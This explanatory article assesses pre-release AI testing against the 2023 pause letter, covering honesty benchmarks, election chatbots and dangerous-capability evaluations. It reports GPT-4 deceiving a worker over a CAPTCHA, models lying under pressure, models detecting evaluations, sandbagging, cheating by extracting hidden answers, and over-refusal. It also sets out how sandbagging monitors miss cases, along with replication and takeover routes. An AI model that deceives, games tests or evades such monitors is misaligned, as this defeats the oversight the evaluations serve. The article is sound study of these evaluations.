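# Testing AI systems before release against the standards of the 2023 pause letter

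## What the 2023 letter asked for

Before releasing a large AI system, developers test what it can do and how it tends to behave, and they try to break its protections before outsiders do. Since 2023, government institutes and independent organisations have also run some of these tests. There is no agreed standard that a system must meet before public release. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, proposed an unusually demanding one.

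The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. It published the letter eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest publicly available language model. Hendrix (2023) reported in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* that more than 1,000 people had signed by 29 March. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. The total on the letter's page has since reached 31,810.

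Few of those people contributed to the text. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote it in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Everyone else saw it only when FLI asked them to sign. FLI's accompanying publications are therefore the best guide to the letter's meaning, though signatories may have read it differently.

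### The requests

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months". It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue. As a proxy for "more powerful", FLI suggested the total computation used in a training run, so that a pause could apply to every run above some threshold, but it did not name the threshold.

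The letter asked labs to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols with independent experts. Outside experts would audit and oversee these protocols, which should ensure that systems adhering to them are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This guarantee depends on following the protocols rather than on testing a finished model. It is a larger promise than a good test result for one model because it also covers systems that nobody has built yet.

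FLI also wanted researchers to focus on making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". It listed institutions that developers and policymakers should build in parallel, including new regulators, liability rules and "a robust auditing and certification ecosystem".

### A strict standard and its footnote

The phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" comes from criminal law, where a prosecutor must prove guilt to that standard. FLI reversed the burden by asking developers to prove to the same standard that their systems were safe, and frontier training would stay on hold until they could.

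In a footnote, FLI wrote that "ample legal precedent exists" for this standard. Its one example was the AI principles adopted by the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. FLI wrote that these principles "require" that AI systems "function appropriately and do not pose unreasonable safety risk". It quoted that wording accurately from principle 1.4 of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which covers normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. But the principle supports the standard poorly, for two reasons.

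The OECD principle uses the word "should", and the OECD describes its Recommendations as "not legally binding" but as a political commitment that adhering countries will do their best to carry out.

The other is that the principle sets a weaker test. In a courtroom, "reasonable" describes doubt, so it sets how sure the court has to be. The OECD's text uses "unreasonable" to describe risk, which limits how much danger is acceptable without setting how sure anyone must be that the danger is within that limit. If a medical chatbot gave harmful advice once in a million conversations, a regulator might well call that a reasonable risk. FLI's phrase is about whether anyone has shown that the rate is one in a million and not one in ten thousand. The OECD's 2024 revision of the principle added security risks and a call for ways to override or shut down a misbehaving system, but kept the word "unreasonable".

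The most sensible reading of the letter probably combines the two ideas and requires a developer to prove, beyond a reasonable doubt, that the remaining risk is reasonable. The Future of Life Institute moved some way towards this within three weeks. Its paper for governments, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), proposed that accredited outside auditors certify powerful systems before release, along the lines of the "conformity assessments" in the European Union's draft AI law. The scheme would cover general-purpose models, models trained with a large amount of computation, and systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. To get a certificate, a developer would have to demonstrate that it had taken "appropriate measures" against risk, disclose any "residual risks deemed tolerable", and follow established protocols for keeping the harm from them low.

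FLI did not specify who would make that judgement. The omission is awkward because the same paper criticised the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, for letting organisations "accept" the risks they create for society. The paper repeated the strict phrase only for lawyers and financial advisers who rely on an AI system, who would have to demonstrate beyond a reasonable doubt that the system observes duties of loyalty and care comparable to a human's. By September FLI had changed its wording again. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) called for deployment licences to depend on developers "proving their systems are safe, secure, and ethical", and did not mention tolerable risk.

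### The early objection

Some people who wanted a pause refused to sign the letter because of this standard. They knew of no audit or protocol that could show a future AI system to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and they did not want to imply that one might be found in six months. They also worried that if the labs agreed on some protocol and declared the standard met, signatories who objected that no adequate protocol existed would have to explain why they had asked for one.

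Defenders of the letter noted that it asked for a pause of "at least" six months, which could last until somebody found a protocol that worked. Opponents of a pause argued that if release requires proof and no method can supply it, a temporary moratorium becomes permanent by default. The hard case for opponents was a system that hides its intentions even under close examination.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) conceded that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It had less to offer on method. The instruments cited in its April paper were benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. One of them, MACHIAVELLI, measures power-seeking and ethical violations. A benchmark can rank models against each other, but it cannot rule out failure on a task that nobody thought to include, and even a clean run of tests only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. The objection about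 method therefore stood, though critics of the objection did establish that testers could already check for some dangerous abilities, even if they could not yet check whether a model had the right aims.

### Eight adjectives without definitions

The letter does not define any of the eight adjectives. It also sets no pass mark for them, because it puts the word "more" in front of them, and a system can become more accurate and still be wrong half the time. The April paper goes further for some of the adjectives than for others.

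| Adjective | Nearest thing to a definition in *Policymaking in the Pause* |
|---|---|
| Accurate | None; FLI wanted tools that let the public judge whether content is true |
| Safe | The terms of the certificate: risks mitigated, leftover risks disclosed |
| Interpretable | An opaque model can report the logic behind its output in an understandable way |
| Transparent | None for the model as a whole; users should learn of conflicts of interest behind an answer |
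| Robust | The system performs reliably in unexpected circumstances, and its operators can evaluate this |
| Aligned | The system learns and performs in line with intended expectations, intentions and values |
| Trustworthy | None |
| Loyal | The system puts the best interests of the end user first |

The entries for "interpretable", "robust" and "aligned" come from a list of research areas that FLI wanted governments to fund. They describe goals, and a tester would have to add much more detail before scoring a system against them, such as how reliable it must be and in which unexpected circumstances. "Trustworthy" may not be a separate property, because the OECD uses "trustworthy AI" as the umbrella term for everything its principles cover.

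Some of the adjectives can also conflict. FLI's example was a general-purpose assistant whose developer has a financial reason to make it subtly prefer a certain airline when someone books a flight. The assistant does what its developer intended, so by one reading it is aligned, but it is not loyal to the traveller. Anyone testing for alignment has to decide first whose intentions count, and FLI left that open.

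### The vocabulary of testing

No pause followed. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote for FLI in *The Pause Letter* that the companies "have not paused" and had if anything sped up. In July 2026, staff of several AI companies signed a joint statement on the risks, but they did not ask any company to slow down (Fortune, 2026). Testing grew anyway. In 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements under which a US government centre evaluates models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

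Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models of its time) and wants to know whether it could break into a company's computer network. The developer builds 50 practice networks, has the model try to break into each one, and counts the successes. This is an *evaluation*, a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do, with a stated scoring method.

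Because the model had instructions to do its best, the test is a *capability evaluation*. A *propensity evaluation* measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The developer might give the model an ordinary job, such as tidying a database, leave a colleague's password in plain view, and record whether the model uses it without anyone suggesting it. A good result on one kind of test is little evidence of a good result on the other, because a model that can break into all 50 networks may never do so unprompted, while a less capable model may try repeatedly.

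*Elicitation* is the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. The model might get into 5 of the 50 networks when given only an instruction, but 20 when given hacking tools, extra training and a hundred attempts at each. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers made too little effort, and readers cannot tell which unless the testers describe what they tried.

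A *safeguard* is a measure meant to stop a model from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for attack code. Safeguards complicate capability tests, since a model that refuses every request scores zero whatever its ability. Safeguards also need their own tests, such as *red teaming*, in which people or programs try to make the system fail. For example, the developer might pay professional hackers to look for prompts that get past the filter.

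Results also depend on how much the testers can see. In a *black-box test*, they only send the model requests and read its replies. In a *white-box test*, they also use the model's weights, the numbers set by training, or its internal activity. They might look for internal signs that the model has recognised the password exercise as a test. Such checks are needed because, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now distinguish evaluations from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly.

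The version that testers receive also matters. A *checkpoint* is a saved version of a model from some point in its training. If outside testers receive a checkpoint from three weeks before release and the developer keeps training, they will have tested a model that the public never uses. Developers usually report test results in a *system card*, a document they publish alongside the model. The Future of Life Institute picked out an example from the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI described how testers could prompt the model to trick a freelance worker into solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out.

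None of this amounts to *certification*, which is a finding by an authorised body that a system meets a stated standard. If the model breaks into 2 of the 50 networks, that is a test result. To certify the model, somebody has to decide that 2 is few enough, and somebody with the authority to do so has to confirm that the model met that standard. An audit comes closer to certification than a test does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders verify developers' safety claims and assess their systems against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. Such an auditor could establish that the developer ran all 50 trials and counted honestly, but still have no power to approve or block the release.

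### The main testing bodies

Four organisations outside the developers do much of the testing.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It began with capability tests and more recently added research on whether agents take actions no human intended. It accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models.

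Apollo Research, which started in London, specialises in testing whether models deceive people or pursue goals covertly.

The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that evaluates frontier models and researches ways to make them safer.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests mainly for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page uses the centre's new name. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI on 29 September 2026, the day technology companies signed a separate accord. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*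 (2026) reported that in November the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

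## Accurate and honest: two tests of whether a model can be believed

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a refund takes five days when it takes thirty. The model may have lacked reliable information and produced a plausible number, which researchers call *hallucination*. Or it may answer "thirty" when asked plainly, but have written "five" here because it was instructed to keep customers happy. More knowledge might prevent the hallucination, but it wouldn't stop the model from lying in the second case.

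Many tests of truthfulness cannot distinguish between these failures because they only compare a model's answers with the facts. Two benchmarks are better at separating them. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures what a model knows and how often it answers when it should have declined. MASK, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures whether a model contradicts, under pressure, the answers it gives when asked plainly.

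### Knowing when to decline

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used an AI agent to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Each question has one short answer, and the agent filtered out questions that were ambiguous or too easy.

Models answer from memory, without web search. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades the replies. For one question, about the heat content of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8. The grader would mark "25" as partially correct, "28" as incorrect and "I'm not certain" as not attempted.

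Artificial Analysis calculates three scores from these grades. The table applies them to two imaginary models, each asked 1,000 questions. Model A gets 700 right, gets 200 wrong, and declines 100. Model B gets 500 right, gets 50 wrong, and declines 450.

| Score | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers ÷ all questions | 70% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | Wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly | 67% | 10% |
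| Net score | 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions | 50 | 45 |

A's hallucination rate of 67% covers only the 300 questions it did not get right. It answered 200 of these wrongly and declined the other 100. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all A's answers that are false, which is 22%, or 200 of the 900 questions it answered.

The net score puts A slightly ahead because it penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one. That may suit a pub quiz, but it doesn't suit a nurse checking a drug dose, where a wrong answer could harm a patient. If the penalty for a wrong answer is *k* times the reward for a right one, A scores 700 − 200*k* points and B scores 500 − 50*k*, so B scores higher when *k* is greater than 4/3.

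Another problem is that a model can score well by declining to answer. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate and a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, and 80 are correct, it is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and someone who relies on its stated confidence will get twice as many errors as they expected.

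AA-Omniscience tests calibration only indirectly, since the models never state a percentage. The net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one half. A calibrated model that answered ten questions at 60% confidence would get about six right and four wrong, for a net gain of two. But its hallucination rate on those ten would be 100%, because it declined none of the four it got wrong. A high hallucination rate can therefore come from overconfidence or from reasonable guessing, though a model that answers at 60% confidence is arguably ignoring the instruction to answer only when confident.

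### Scores in autumn 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, and added new ones. The resulting version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Because the questions changed, scores on it are not directly comparable with scores on the previous version.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at its maximum effort setting, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, is therefore roughly 57%, which is closer to model A's rate than to model B's. In "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", Artificial Analysis (November 2026) reported a similar rate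 of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

Google's models behave very differently. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort share the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest, 8%. A small model can get a low rate by declining most questions, so the rate means little without an accuracy figure.

On the original questions, the best net score rose from 4.8 for Claude Opus 4.1 in November 2025 to 44 for GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis found. Results for Anthropic's models suggest that much of the progress came from more correct answers. Accuracy rose from 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 67% for Claude Fable 5.1, and their net scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 31% of all questions to 24%. But among the questions each model did not answer correctly, the implied share of wrong answers rose from about half to nearly three-quarters.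 This comparison is not quite even, because the questions the newer model missed are probably harder.

A model can also guess less without knowing much more. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, while accuracy rose only modestly. Outside measurements like this are useful because developers can revise their own. According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI raised some of Astra's published scores around its launch and kept changing others afterwards.

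### Saying one thing and believing another

A wrong answer on AA-Omniscience may be a bluff or a sincere mistake. To tell a lie from a mistake, a tester needs independent evidence of what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) obtained this evidence in *The MASK Benchmark* by asking about the same fact in two ways.

Their 1,500 examples each concern a fact that anyone can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). The researchers send the model a *pressure prompt*, which describes a situation where a false statement would be useful. They then ask about the fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. A second model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims.

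If the model answers 11.4% each time someone asks neutrally but writes 5% in a press statement for a politician, MASK counts the 5% as a lie. If the model gives 9% in both settings, it is honest but inaccurate. If its neutral answers keep changing, MASK records that it has no belief and does not count a lie. "Belief" here means only a consistent answer without pressure, so the test does not depend on whether a model believes things as a person does.

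*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of this pressure in a table. Some prompts give the model a role in which the truth is inconvenient. Others ask it to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, stand by something false it said earlier, or write disinformation.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. The honesty score is 100% minus the lying rate, which gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.4%. This score overstates honesty, because evasive answers raise it just as honest ones do. None of the main models stated its belief openly in more than 46% of cases.

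These models are now several generations old, so their percentages are weak evidence about Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. A more durable finding is that, across 27 models, those trained with more computation were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means identical rankings) but, if anything, less honest (a correlation of −0.60). A developer therefore cannot cite better factual scores as evidence of greater honesty.

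The measurement is fairly noisy. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, and its answers matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. Both results support the method, but a gap as small as the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which lied in 28% of cases, may mean nothing.

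It is also unclear whether MASK measures lying or obedience. A model that writes a false press statement on request does not deceive the person who asked for it, although it may help that person deceive others. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not check for it in each reply, so a high lying rate might reflect a model that follows bad instructions too readily. Some of their evidence fits this reading. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the score of one small model, Llama-2-7B, by 12.2 percentage points, though many lies remained.

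MASK counts only false statements, so a model could score perfectly while leaving out facts that its user needed. The benchmark also does not measure whether models covertly deceive people in pursuit of a goal, which requires different tests.

### Why "trustworthy" resists a single score

The Future of Life Institute did not define "trustworthy", but NIST had done so two months before the letter, in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. NIST's trustworthy system is:

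- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias under control

NIST's list includes accuracy under "valid and reliable" but does not include honesty in MASK's sense. NIST set no pass marks, and it warned that the characteristics often conflict. For example, methods that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are scarce. It also said trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic. That is a good reason not to average the scores, since a high score for privacy would then offset a dangerously low one for safety.

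Artificial Analysis would rank models A and B in opposite orders on the same answers, depending on which of its scores is used. A wins on the net score. B wins on the company's overall Intelligence Index, in which AA-Omniscience accounts for 15 points out of 100, with up to 10 for accuracy and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate. A would get 8.7 of those points and B 9.5. A buyer couldn't tell from either total that A gave four times as many wrong answers as B.

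Researchers have tried to test trustworthiness as a whole. In *DecodingTrust* (2023), Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in eight areas, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. GPT-4 usually did better on standard tests but was easier to mislead with hostile prompts, apparently because it followed instructions more closely. *TrustLLM* (2024), by Sun, Huang and colleagues, compared 16 models on six dimensions and found that some were so cautious that they refused harmless requests. Both papers found trade-offs that an average score would have hidden. No single trust benchmark has replaced them, and testers now rely more on separate tests of narrower properties, such as AA-Omniscience for guessing and MASK for lying.

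### Seven chatbots and the voting rules

AA-Omniscience and MASK both test models on their own, without the web search, extra instructions and filters added in the products the public uses. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven such products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features in Google Search. The firm Dewey Digital ran the test, using the exact wording of popular searches that Google's autocomplete suggested.

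Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in the October sample contained outdated or wrong facts. A smaller share, 5.9%, could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's voting answers contained outdated or wrong facts, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

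Claude's result is compatible with the lead that Anthropic's models hold on accuracy in AA-Omniscience, because remembering expert facts is little help with rules that differ between states and often between counties, and that can change from one election to the next. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) also describes this difficulty. A chatbot has to find the current rule and recognise when a page is out of date.

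Anthropic offered another explanation, saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, as NPR reported in "AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters" (November 2026). If so, some of the errors came from a version of Claude that ordinary voters do not use. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web interface, which considerably weakens Anthropic's explanation. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, but checking this would require repeating the test.

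The reported failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. An incomplete answer may contain no false statements, so counting only false statements could give a lower rate.

AA-Omniscience's net score does not penalize a model for declining to answer, but voters who get no answer still don't know where or when to vote, even though they haven't been given false information. On the same voting questions, the chatbots refused, returned an error or gave no answer 32% of the time in Spanish, against 14% in English.

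OpenAI announced in an October update to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now uses voting rules from Democracy Works, which compiles them with state and local election officials. This could make ChatGPT more accurate about registration deadlines without changing how often the underlying model guesses about other subjects.

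## Safe: testing for dangerous abilities, from GPT-4 to the models of 2026

When developers test whether a frontier model is safe to release, they look mostly for abilities that could do severe damage, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended networks, or operating beyond human control. A model that lacks the ability to cause a harm cannot cause it, whatever its aims and whoever is using it. Developers have relied on this reasoning since GPT-4, but by 2026 they could no longer rely on it for some of these harms.

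### The GPT-4 trial

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a US nonprofit, tested early versions of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. ARC's evaluation team later became METR. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* begins its list of evaluations with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could copy itself onto other computers, obtain money and computing power, and keep running without human help. The testers connected the model to a program that let it run commands on a server, then gave it smaller tasks it would need to complete along the way, such as installing a language model on a new machine or hiring a freelance worker online. The CAPTCHA episode in the GPT-4 system card came from this trial. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. A researcher operated the web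 browser for it, so the episode is better evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone than that it could act alone.

According to the system card, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating autonomously. But ARC could not train the model further for the task, and it never had the version OpenAI released, which had improvements relevant to some of the failures. The conclusion looks right in retrospect. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) estimates that GPT-4 has a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a person four minutes, and surviving independently would require far more ability than that.

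### The inability argument

ARC's reasoning was an early *inability argument*. The argument has five steps:

1. Name a harm and a route by which a model could cause it.
2. Identify a task that the model would have to complete along that route.
3. Build a test that is no harder than the real task.
4. Put enough effort into elicitation for the model to show its full ability.
5. If the model still fails, conclude that it cannot cause the harm by that route.

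A model that escaped its developer's control would have to rent servers, pay for them and avoid detection for months to survive. If it is tested with good tools and many attempts and still cannot set up one undefended server, it almost certainly cannot do the rest. Passing the test would be much weaker evidence that it could survive, since the real task is harder.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on knowing what the model is trying to do or whether its safeguards work. Even a thief who stole the model and removed its safeguards would not have a dangerous tool. The argument's main limitation is that it covers only the routes somebody thought to name.

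### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It considered three routes to a loss of control:

- **AI research automation:** AI makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, or otherwise sets off very rapid progress.
- **Rogue replication:** a model acquires and keeps the resources to run independently of humans, and evades shutdown.
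- **Sabotage:** a model undermines work inside the company that develops it.

METR regards automation and replication as precursors to an AI takeover, and considers a takeover unlikely if models can do neither.

To measure ability, METR used a *time horizon*, the length of task at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The length is the time a human expert needs, so the model's own speed does not matter. METR's suite at the time had about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR hired skilled professionals to attempt the task and averaged their successful times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It then ran the model on the tasks and fitted a curve to the results, roughly of this form:

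chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 26 minutes. Those two points put *b* at about 0.83, which gives GPT-5 roughly a 26% chance on an eight-hour task. It could therefore complete some tasks much longer than its 50% horizon, and someone who could try ten times might accept those odds. But repeated attempts help less than the odds suggest. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

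A score like this supports an inability argument only if the model was trying. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave several outside testers access to GPT-5's *chain of thought*, the working that a model writes out before it answers. METR had another AI model review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped to establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating.

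METR could not observe how OpenAI had trained the model, so it sent the company a checklist of questions. METR published a summary of the answers for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released three months after GPT-5. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also stated that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR did not verify these statements and assumed in its evaluation that they were true.

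METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose these risks, as were models that improved on it by no more than GPT-5 had improved on OpenAI's earlier model o3. METR later acknowledged that this was somewhat circular, because it assumed a limit on the progress it was trying to forecast. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, METR instead projected the trend in time horizons six months ahead. Its worst case for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and it used 20 hours as a cautious upper limit.

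No experiment shows that a model with a 20-hour horizon is safe. On automation, METR argued that checking and correcting AI-written code can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, so researchers could not become ten times faster until models were reliable enough to work with very little review. METR also noted that models did worse in messy real settings than on its tasks. Some could solve hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. These reasons are sensible, but they are judgements about where danger begins, and measuring a model's time horizon cannot confirm them.

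### What can go wrong with a failed test

The most common problem is weak elicitation. Testers run a model inside a *scaffold*, a program that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold but less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. Testing only in Codex would have underestimated the model by a factor of almost three. Faulty tasks also lower the estimate. When METR removed seven of them, the horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes.

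Neither correction changed METR's conclusion, because the model was still far below the level of ability that worried METR. As models approach that level, errors of the same size can overturn an argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities.

A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise its tests. METR used an automated monitor to look for signs of sandbagging in the model's reasoning from 51 runs. The monitor flagged seven runs, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The same monitor had caught 79% of an earlier set of artificial examples, so a clean result is only moderate evidence that a model is not sandbagging, and weaker evidence if the model does not write down its plan.

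As models become more capable, the tests also run out of hard tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or longer. Since May, it has warned that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

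| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but without the direct measurement that had supported this conclusion for GPT-5. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

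### Exam questions and a laboratory trial

METR can test models on samples of the software work it is worried about, but testers cannot ask a model to make a dangerous virus, so biology evaluations rely heavily on questions. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures. Götting and colleagues (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions from their own specialities.

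A model that gives good answers may still not make a beginner competent in a laboratory. To test this more directly, OpenAI had a panel of experts try their own biological scenarios on a version of GPT-5 that does not refuse requests, then rate how much its guidance would help a novice. This is more realistic than an exam, but it still relies on experts guessing what a beginner could do.

In "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either help from mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

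Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant either. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The result is good evidence against a huge benefit for novices in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a modest one.

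The trial helps correct the impression, which the exam scores alone would have given, that a novice with a chatbot could outperform a virologist. But it took so long that developers had released stronger models by the time Hong and colleagues published, and no developer could repeat such a trial for every release. The trial also left out trained biologists, who have the practical skills that novices lack and might gain more from expert advice.

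### Past the threshold

Anthropic sets two thresholds for a model's ability to help make chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, covers new ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2, which it called "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

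Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Anthropic therefore no longer argues that its models are safe because they lack the ability to help with known weapons, and it has little margin left to argue this for new ones.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI has passed its own highest threshold, which it calls Critical. A model can reach it in either of two ways, as OpenAI explained before the release of GPT-6 Astra:

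- It finds previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, and develops working attacks on them, without human help.
- It plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level below Critical. In August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. This wording puts the burden of proof where the pause letter wanted it, because OpenAI stopped treating the model as incapable once it could no longer show that it was, without waiting for proof that it was capable. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold.

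Astra's release shows that a developer can still release a model with a dangerous ability by arguing that safeguards will stop people from misusing that ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and anyone can use it. Organisations that do biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos.

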